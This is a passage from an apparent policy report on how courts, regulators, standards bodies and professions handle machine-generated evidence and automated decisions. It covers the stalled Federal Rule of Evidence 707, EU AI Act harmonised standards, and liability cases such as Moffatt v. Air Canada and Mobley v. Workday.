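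The committee's note takes a middle position. If nobody can explain the process, a court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not proved it reliable. That party can still succeed by showing how developers trained the system and that validation studies found a low error rate. This seems right if the tests are demanding enough. Testing the horse model on pictures without tags would have exposed the problem that tests on more pictures from the same collection would have missed.

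### The objections to Rule 707

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, objected that the term includes technology that isn't AI. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried about location data and surveillance footage that courts already routinely admit.

The revised draft answers this by covering only AI, which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. The Department of Justice replied that it uses a different definition, and that many common tools combine AI with other software. Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording is better, because the need for scrutiny depends on what the software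 does rather than how it was built. A tool that analyses a phone's messages and picks out the key members of a gang produces a conclusion, while one that only copies the phone's contents does not. A rule limited to AI could also miss faulty software that follows fixed rules, such as Horizon.

The Washington Legal Foundation also argued that Rule 707 would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A party might see the rule as permission to replace an expensive expert, whom the other side could cross-examine, with machine output. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". She is right that the rule would add a requirement where authentication may now be the only one. The revised draft reduces the incentive further, since a party would ordinarily still have to pay for an expert to satisfy the judge.

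Disputes over training data and error rates are expensive, and critics told the committee that the rule would favour parties with unlimited resources, who could also use it to cause delay. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) adds that many developers are reluctant to reveal their methods, which could leave a small firm unable to use a good tool.

But the current approach is expensive too. If a court admits software output with little proof, the opposing side has to pay someone to show what is wrong with it, often without access to the system. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that a rule was not premature, although her clients generally cannot afford a lawyer. Rule 707 would move much of the initial cost to the party that chose to use the software. That is fairer when the party is a prosecutor or an insurer than when it is an injured worker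 whose only evidence comes from an app.

The Department of Justice opposes Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that the problem had not yet come up in court and that judges could already ask for an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Some cases support her view. In *United States v Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from an encrypted phone network, with only a vague certificate to explain where they came from. The judge ruled that the spreadsheets were inadmissible under the existing authentication rules unless prosecutors could show more.

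Courts also seem able to handle expert evidence that relies on AI. In a 2024 dispute over a family trust in New York, an expert checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, but could not recall what he had asked it. The judge tried the same calculation and got a different answer each time. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable.

Capra thinks relying on authentication for this is risky, because a judge who follows Rule 901 closely might admit what the judge in *Gogic* excluded. *Gafford* supports him. Owens said that federal defenders were already seeing software do an expert's analysis without an expert to present it. Neither side has good figures on how often this happens, and a shortage of reported rulings proves little, since a lawyer with no clear rule to invoke may not object.

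Abolishing Rule 901(b)(9) would be another way to stop courts from confusing authenticity with reliability. But Capra warned in a 2025 memo that this could have unintended consequences for simple machine evidence, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review. His draft of Rule 707 would keep the provision but make clear that meeting it is not enough to get a machine's conclusion admitted.

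### Evidence that may be fake

Rule 707 would apply only when a party admits that its evidence came from a machine. The committee has drafted a separate rule, Rule 901(c), for deepfakes, which are realistic recordings, images or documents made with AI and presented as genuine.

At present, a party can usually authenticate a video by calling a witness who recognises the people in it. That does not help much with a deepfake, which is made to look like them. Under the draft, the side challenging the video would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it with generative AI. The side offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. A defendant therefore could not force prosecutors to prove a video genuine just by calling it fake.

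A good deepfake may leave nothing for the challenger to find, and Shapiro asked how anyone could then meet the initial requirement. Capra accepted the difficulty but suggested that a challenger could point to other signs, such as the device the file came from. This may work for a party who can examine the device, but many people will have only a copy of the file.

It is also uncertain whether courts need the rule yet. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45 percent) replied. Only 15 had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Of the judges who had not, 82 percent said they would require some initial showing before looking into such a claim, much as the draft does, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

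The figure of 15 is a count of challenges, so it excludes deepfakes that nobody suspected and unfounded claims that a judge never had to hear. One judge described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after fabricating audio-visual evidence that led to someone else's indictment. The judge learned of the fabrication only at sentencing.

Some committee members thought that judges could treat deepfakes like any other forgery, and noted that offering one as evidence is already a crime. Furman replied that deepfakes are unusually easy to make, hard to detect and persuasive to a jury. The committee chose to keep the draft in reserve while it sought more advice.

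### The October 2026 meeting

The committee discussed both proposals with panels of outside experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned that it was becoming harder to tell whether audio and video were authentic. The committee appeared split.

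Less than three weeks later, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. Even if they revive it, no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years, according to a May calculation in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the province's civil rules committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, how its developer trained it and what prompts they gave it.

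None of these rules would apply when an automated assessment is used to harm someone before a trial. In *Gatlin v Welle* (2025), a man sued over his arrest and imprisonment in St. Louis, which were based largely on an incorrect facial recognition match. The software had searched a database of mostly people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers using it had no training. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not govern arrest warrants, and most criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so a judge may never ask whether the software was reliable.

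## Who should set the standards for automated assessment?

Rules of evidence apply only when a dispute reaches a court, and a lot can go wrong before then, as the wrongful arrest in St. Louis showed. Standards for building, testing and using software can apply earlier. They might cover how many honest people a fraud model may flag, what a laboratory must test before it uses DNA software, or what a reviewer has to check before accepting an output.

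Legislatures set general duties for automated assessment, and regulators fill in some of the details. Technical standards bodies, most of them private, bring experts together to agree on specifications. International organisations write treaties and guidelines for governments, and professions such as law and medicine make rules for their own members.

| | Technical expertise | Democratic authority | Independence from developers | Power to compel |
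|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and regulators | Often limited, though regulators can hire specialists | Strong for legislatures, indirect for regulators | Fairly good, but governments also build and use these systems | Strong |
| Technical standards bodies | Strong on engineering, weaker on rights | Weak | Weak, because developers employ many of the experts | None alone, but considerable when a law relies on the standard |
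| International organisations | Varies | Indirect, through member governments | Fairly good | Treaties bind states that ratify them; guidelines bind nobody |
| Professions | Strong on the work, often weak on software | Weak, unless a statute backs them | Fairly good, though they also protect their members | Strong over members, none over developers |

None of these options is strong in every column, so most arrangements combine two or more. In the most ambitious, the EU's AI Act, a legislature sets the duties and private standards bodies work out what those duties require in practice.

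### How a European harmonised standard works

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to use training data that are sufficiently representative. A developer can't tell from those words what error rate is low enough or how to measure representativeness. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that supplies such details. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, with legislation setting the essential requirements and standards bodies writing the specifications.

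For the AI Act, the process has five steps:

1. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. It made its first request in May 2023 and revised it in June 2025. The ten areas include data quality, accuracy, record keeping and human oversight.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, writes a draft. Experts join this committee, called JTC 21, through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and advise but have no vote.
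3. The national bodies publish the draft for comment and vote on it. Normally a second, formal vote follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, under Article 40, a high-risk system that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers.

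The last step is called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards explains that it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that a system breaks the law despite meeting the standard. Developers may ignore the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance another way. The presumption is especially valuable because the developers of most high-risk systems used in benefits, recruitment or policing assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

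The European Commission can refuse a standard at the fourth step, and it has already turned one down informally. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and many companies hoped following it would satisfy the Act. In a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, the Commission said that "risk" means fundamentally different things in this standard and in the Act. Broadly, the standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

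CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a new quality management standard, EN 18286, which covers the procedures a developer follows when designing, testing and monitoring a system. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and the Commission published the reference on 14 October. It is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. Meeting it gives a developer a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A developer could meet the standard in full and still train a fraud model on unrepresentative data, because a separate article, Article 10, governs the data.

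This presumption also differs from the English presumption that a computer was working correctly, because it concerns only whether a system complies with the Act, not whether a particular output is true. A fraud model that meets every standard can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Which evidence systems the Act treats as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. Three of its entries concern evidence directly:

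- Systems that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate the reliability of evidence when investigating or prosecuting crimes.
- Systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. This entry also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution.
- Systems that help officials to examine asylum, visa and residence applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence.

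Developers of these systems must meet the requirements on data, accuracy, logging and oversight from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this date is fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late.

The three entries leave gaps. A program that scores a witness statement for credibility clearly evaluates the reliability of evidence in the Act's sense, but this is less certain for a program that produces evidence by calculating a likelihood ratio from a DNA sample. None of the entries covers an insurer that checks a customer's photographs for signs of fraud, because an insurer is neither a court nor a law enforcement authority. Horizon would not have been covered either, because it was rule-based bookkeeping software.

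### Where the drafts on oversight and data stand

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline. It lists the quality management standard as published and the other standards as still in development.

The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is fairly advanced. Germany's standards body published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft has sections on:

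- making reviewers aware of automation bias, and testing for it
- functions that let a reviewer disregard, override or reverse an output
- how quickly a reviewer has to react, and what happens when reviewers are overloaded
- the competence and independence of people who check biometric matches.

Testing for automation bias would be a real advance, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act only requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of the bias, and awareness may not be enough. How useful the test is will depend on what developers have to measure and what result counts as failure. Developers will also usually test their systems on volunteers or their own staff, who may be more alert than a benefits officer with a long queue.

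It may be hard for the standard to cover that officer's working conditions. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A standard can therefore more easily require an override button than enough staff to use it. The draft has a section on measures that the developer leaves to the deployer, but the deployer's duty to provide competent and supported reviewers comes from Article 26.

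The work on data standards is harder for outsiders to follow. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page for the draft prEN 18284, says the standard will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. Those measures would help with accuracy, relevance and equal treatment, but they would not establish that an institution obtained the data lawfully or that a claimant can contest the data. A separate draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, listed both drafts as under development in July.

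To catch up, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. If the vote after the public comment period is positive, they can publish a standard without a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will then address the comments in the next version. If a trade union found a serious flaw in a draft, the standard could therefore be published with that flaw, and the Commission would have to notice it independently before granting the presumption. The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that critics think a smaller drafting group and shortened steps weaken the principle of consensus.

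### Do private bodies end up making political choices?

Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement in a 2021 article, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act. They argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. These bodies are private, have little experience with fundamental rights, and are hard for consumer groups to influence. The European Parliament cannot veto their standards.

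The objection is persuasive only if the standards involve value judgements, and a standard on bias almost certainly does. Suppose a fraud model screens two groups of 10,000 claimants each. In group A, 2 percent of the claims are fraudulent, and in group B, 1 percent are. In each group, the model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims, and 15 percent of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

| | Group A | Group B |
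|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 180 | 90 |
| All flags | 1,200 | 600 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 1,020 of 9,800 | 510 of 9,900 |
| Risk of a flag for an honest claimant | 10.4% | 5.2% |

Flags are equally likely to be right in both groups, which is one reasonable idea of equal treatment. But an honest person in group A is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, which violates another. If the developer reduced the wrong flags in group A until honest people in both groups had the same 5.2 percent risk of being flagged, 26 percent of the flags in group A would be right, compared with 15 percent in group B. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that when the underlying rates differ between groups, a model that makes mistakes cannot have equally reliable flags in both groups and also the same rates of wrongly flagged and missed cases.

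Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more. An engineer can explain the consequences of each choice but has no special authority to choose. If a standard left the decision to each developer, companies with products to sell would be making it.

The best defence of the system is in the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman about a complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical skill found mostly in industry, and companies are the main users of the result. The Commission decides what to request and whether to accept it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and scope. Governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard once the Commission has published its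 reference, but the Commission then decides whether to withdraw the reference.

The Commission also disputes that industry dominates. It cites a questionnaire in which more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia. A small-business association leads the working group for risk and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness.

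It is hard to know how much weight to give that questionnaire, because the Commission says it has no official statistics on participation, and the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. A head count also does not measure influence. The main European consumer group in this field receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on all standards, not only those for AI, while a large developer can pay several engineers to attend every meeting. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such groups to contribute.

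The Commission's own review is also limited. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a draft that is consistent with the law and meets the terms of the request. If the Act is compatible with either idea of equal treatment in the example above, the committee could choose one, and the Commission would have no clear ground to object.

### Who may read the standards?

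Until recently, people often had to pay to read harmonised standards, because standards bodies earn money from selling them. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight.

In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations had asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that decision. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards form part of EU law through their legal effects and people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and others.

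Once the Commission has published the reference to the standard on data quality, a lawyer for someone harmed by a high-risk system can ask the Commission for the standard and check whether the developer followed it.

But the ruling concerned finished standards. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that it must refuse access to them if disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires it. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should also not circulate outside the bodies involved. So a citizen may be able to read which measure of bias the committee chose without learning who argued for it or what the alternatives were.

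Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about EU institutions. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She later found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she still asked the Commission to make the process more open, as announced on 27 November in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

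Publishing the minutes would let outsiders see a value judgement being made, but would not change who makes it. Dividing the work would be better. A legislature or regulator could decide, after public debate, what share of honest claimants a benefit office may flag and which kind of equality takes priority. The standards body would then specify how to measure both, which sample sizes to use and how to report the results. The regulator would need to set different limits for different consequences, because a flag that leads to a phone call does less harm than one that stops a payment.

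Article 41 of the AI Act already lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards are missing or inadequate. A system that meets them also gets a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning to use this power but might reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

### What the international proposals would require

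The EU's standards do not apply to a court in Brazil or a crime laboratory in Texas. International organisations have proposed rules with wider reach, but most have little legal force.

| Proposal | What it would require | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's guidelines for courts (2025) | Human oversight, transparency, auditability, and checks on what AI tools produce | No |
| Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Laws or other measures to protect human rights, with remedies for people affected | Yes, for states that ratify it once it is in force |
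| CEPEJ's report on AI in the judiciary (2026) | Nothing; it describes the tools in use | No |
| ISO 21043 on forensic sciences (2018–2025) | Sound procedures from the crime scene to the final report | Only where a law, contract or accreditation body adopts it |

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines on the use of AI in courts in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) says they contain 15 principles, with recommendations for court systems and individual judges. They also cover how to allocate responsibility clearly when a court uses an AI tool, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. Their practical advice to judges includes keeping confidential details out of public chatbots, verifying every output, and not treating general-purpose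 language models as reliable sources of information, according to the news site Odisha Plus (2025).

Nobody can enforce these guidelines, which UNESCO intends as a reference point for national and local rules. They may still be useful, because many courts have nothing else. Fortune (2024) describes a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 44 percent of people working in justice systems said they used AI tools for work, while only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. A judge who wants to question a tool the justice ministry has bought is in a stronger position with a UN document to cite.

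The Framework Convention has more legal weight. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. States that join must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. When a system significantly affects someone's human rights, the state must ensure that the person can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. These requirements are close to the fifth test of legitimate data, the ability to see and contest.

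The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but each state can choose how to address the risks from other private companies. Its duties are broad enough that a government could argue that a short letter about a fraud flag gives a claimant enough information. The claimant cannot take that dispute to an international court under the convention itself. Instead, a conference of the participating states monitors the convention.

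CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's body on the efficiency of justice, counts 176 digital tools used by courts in its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026). It added 51 of them to its count in 2025, and 33 of those 51 support decisions in some way. In Bulgaria, for example, one tool analyses past judgments and drafts new ones for judges. CEPEJ has received no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision, which is reassuring, but it relies on what its national contacts choose to report.

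Its most useful finding is that countries do not systematically collect data on the effects of these tools. It also says that courts often adopt technology without a clear problem to solve. An international standard could hardly set a sensible error rate for software that drafts judgments when no country has measured how often the drafts are wrong or how often judges correct them.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21043, a technical standard for forensic science, in five parts that cover vocabulary, the handling of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. The part on interpretation directs examiners to consider how probable their findings would be under competing explanations, which is the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio in DNA cases. If an examiner reports only that a sample "matches" the suspect, the jury cannot tell how often an innocent person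 would also match.

The ISO standard sets no minimum accuracy for software, so two programs that gave results as different as those of STRmix and TrueAllele could both comply. But the disagreement would be easier to see, because each laboratory would have to state the explanations it compared and how it reached its conclusion. A judge applying a test such as the stalled Rule 707 could use the standard as a checklist. ISO has no power over laboratories, so its standard matters only where somebody else requires compliance.

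### What professions require of their members

Professional bodies can act faster than legislatures, and some can end a member's career. The American Bar Association, a voluntary association of lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can do, but need not be experts, and they must verify outputs to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They must also protect clients' confidential information and correct false statements to a court. Law firm managers must set clear policies and train their staff. The opinion is advisory because each state has its own rules of conduct and disciplines its own lawyers, but those rules mostly follow the association's model.

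The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license American doctors. Under its 2024 policy, physicians who choose to use AI remain responsible for the care that follows, and should be ready to explain why they followed or departed from a recommendation. The policy does not bind doctors by itself, but the federation's member boards can suspend or revoke a licence.

Company auditors have a more demanding rule. Under the international standard ISA 500, an auditor who uses information produced by the company must evaluate whether it is reliable enough, which includes obtaining evidence of its accuracy and completeness where necessary. ISA 220, on managing the quality of an audit, lists automation bias as a threat to professional scepticism. These standards bind auditors in the many countries whose laws or regulators adopt them. They are almost the reverse of the English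 presumption about computers, which let prosecutors rely on Horizon's balances without justifying that reliance. An auditor would have had to justify it, since auditors may not assume that a figure is right just because no one has found a fault in the software.

England and Wales have gone furthest by giving a forensic regulator statutory powers. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 requires the regulator to publish a code of practice, which Parliament must approve. The code, which took effect in October 2023, requires laboratories to show that their methods, including software, are fit for purpose before they use them in casework. The regulator can order someone to stop forensic work that it believes creates a substantial risk to an investigation or to the course of justice. Breaking the code is not in itself a crime and does not automatically exclude the evidence, but courts can take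 the breach into account.

This model scores well in all four columns of the comparison because it combines specialist knowledge with parliamentary approval and independent enforcement. But it covers only the forensic activities that the code defines. A company's bookkeeping software is not one of them, so the regulator could not have examined Horizon.

### Can a reviewer answer for a system they cannot inspect?

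Professional rules are inherently biased toward blaming the professional. A medical board can discipline a doctor but has no authority over the company that built the diagnostic software, and usually none over the hospital that bought it. After a harmful error, the doctor is therefore usually the only party the board can punish, even if the doctor had little control over the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this position well.

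Whether the rule is fair depends on what the reviewer can check. If a chatbot invents a court case, a lawyer can find out in a few minutes by looking the case up, without knowing how the chatbot works, so it is reasonable to hold the lawyer responsible for not checking.

Reviewing a large batch of documents is harder. Opinion 512 says that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read every one if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. This is sensible, because testing can reveal a tool's error rate even when nobody can inspect its code. But if a lawyer checks only 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 6 percent, or nearly 60 wrong summaries in a batch of 1,000. Most lawyers would need a statistician to work that out, and a busy firm may not want to pay for a larger test.

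A radiologist who reads a mammogram alongside an AI system has no separate source to check and sees too few confirmed cancers to measure the system's error rate. If a board held radiologists responsible for every wrong suggestion they accepted, it would be punishing a mistake that, judging by the mammogram experiment, most of their colleagues would also make. Rejecting the AI's advice more often would not protect them, because they would have to justify each rejection, and it would harm more patients if the system is more accurate than they are.

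The medical boards can reply that the patient needs one identifiable person to answer for their care, and that a doctor who could blame the software would have less reason to be careful. That is a good argument for requiring the doctor to explain what happened, but a weaker one for treating the doctor as at fault, because accountability and blame are separate. A board could require an explanation from every doctor who accepted a wrong output and discipline only those who ignored evidence they could have checked.

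Rules work better when they also place duties on the organisation that chose the system. The forensic code requires the laboratory to validate its software, so an analyst does not have to establish its reliability alone. International standards on quality management make an audit firm responsible for the technology its auditors use, and Opinion 512 places some duties on a law firm's managers. But a hospital has little reason to test the software, or to ask the developer for its error rates, if the only rule is that doctors remain responsible.

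Unlike other standards, professional rules can help a reviewer refuse to skip checks. A lawyer whose employer wants to file unchecked AI output can say that they would lose their licence. The temporary staff who handled HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries had no licence or professional body, so nothing comparable would have protected them if they had insisted on checking the payroll records first.

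## Who pays when the output was wrong?

A licensing board can discipline a doctor who accepted a wrong output, but it can't compensate the patient. To get compensation, the patient has to show that somebody is liable. The deployer, the developer and the reviewer are all possible defendants, and each can blame another, or try to blame the software, as Air Canada did.

### The chatbot that was part of the website

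After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could claim the discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said the discount could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

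Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

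Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. That meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Carelessness is often the hardest to prove, because a customer can't see how a company tested its software. But Air Canada offered no information about the chatbot, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

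The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts. Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, describes it in a commentary as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The decision is more useful to customers than to people claiming benefits, because the tribunal based the duty of care on a commercial relationship. In 2007, for example, the English Court of Appeal held that the Child Support Agency owed parents no duty of care when it assessed and collected maintenance.

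### What a claimant has to prove

| Defendant | Typical claim | What the claimant must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Breach of contract or negligence | A promise or duty, a breach of it, and a resulting loss | A member of staff made the decision |
| Developer | Product liability, or discrimination as the deployer's agent | A defect that caused injury or damage, or a screening task that the deployer handed over and that disadvantaged a protected group | The customer made the decision |
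| Reviewer | Professional negligence | That a competent colleague would have rejected the output, and that this would have prevented the harm | Competent colleagues would have accepted it |

Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a claimant rarely needs to sue a benefits officer personally. Doctors are more likely to be sued personally, because many practise independently and carry their own insurance.

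A deployer held liable may try to recover the money from the developer, but the licence often limits what the developer owes, so who finally pays can depend on a contract the injured person never saw.

Few companies are likely to repeat Air Canada's argument. The more common defence is that a human made the decision, and two American cases are testing it.

### Can a software vendor be the employer's agent?

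Workday sells software that companies use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is African American, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 and was rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). He says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, and that another job he was denied closely matched the work he was already doing for the same company on contract.

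Mobley inferred that software had rejected him, and in February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Suing the employers would have meant many separate cases, each with only one or a few rejections as evidence.

The federal laws he relies on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to a note by the law firm Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. If Workday's customers had handed it the traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, Workday could be liable as their agent for how its software did that task. The theory is weaker for a tool that only applies criteria the employer has chosen, such as a required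 licence.

Judge Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact, which do not require proof of intent. Suppose the software advances 15 percent of younger applicants and 10 percent of equally qualified older ones. The claimants would have to show that the software, not the employers' own choices, caused the gap. Workday could then try to justify the factors it used.

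Workday's own tests might help to settle that, but the claimants can't get them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to disclose its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A developer that tests for bias through its lawyers may therefore be able to keep the results from the people its software rejected, who would then have to analyse whatever application records they can get.

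In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants learn of the case and join it. Workday had speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to HR Dive, a news site for human resources staff.

Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Chang (2026) writes in *Algorithm as Agent* that Workday's most natural defence came from *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. But in March 2026 Lin held that the law does cover applicants and that *Loper Bright* had left earlier rulings to that effect in place, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the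 point immediately, according to Law360.

Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned California's discrimination law. The claimants could use this law even if they lived elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the software from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Lin also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring. A claimant could therefore win against the developer without first proving a case against an employer.

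In the same ruling, Lin revived a claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer, who alleges that the software can infer poor health from gaps in work such as medical leave. She dismissed new claims about discrimination against Asian Americans and about Workday's own hiring because the claimants had added them without her permission.

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its tools look only at qualifications, and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". If the evidence shows that recruiters reviewed the applications and often disagreed with the software, the agent theory will be much harder to sustain.

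### nH Predict and the physician who decides

The software nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of six million, and produces a target discharge date. Its developer, naviHealth, manages this care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth, the largest of those insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

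In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the software in articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The software estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge found the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and ordered it to pay for more than three weeks of treatment.

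Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, and her case began in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. But Ross and Herman found a similar case at UnitedHealth. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The software estimated a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealth stopped paying soon after that. Her stay lasted nearly three months and cost almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

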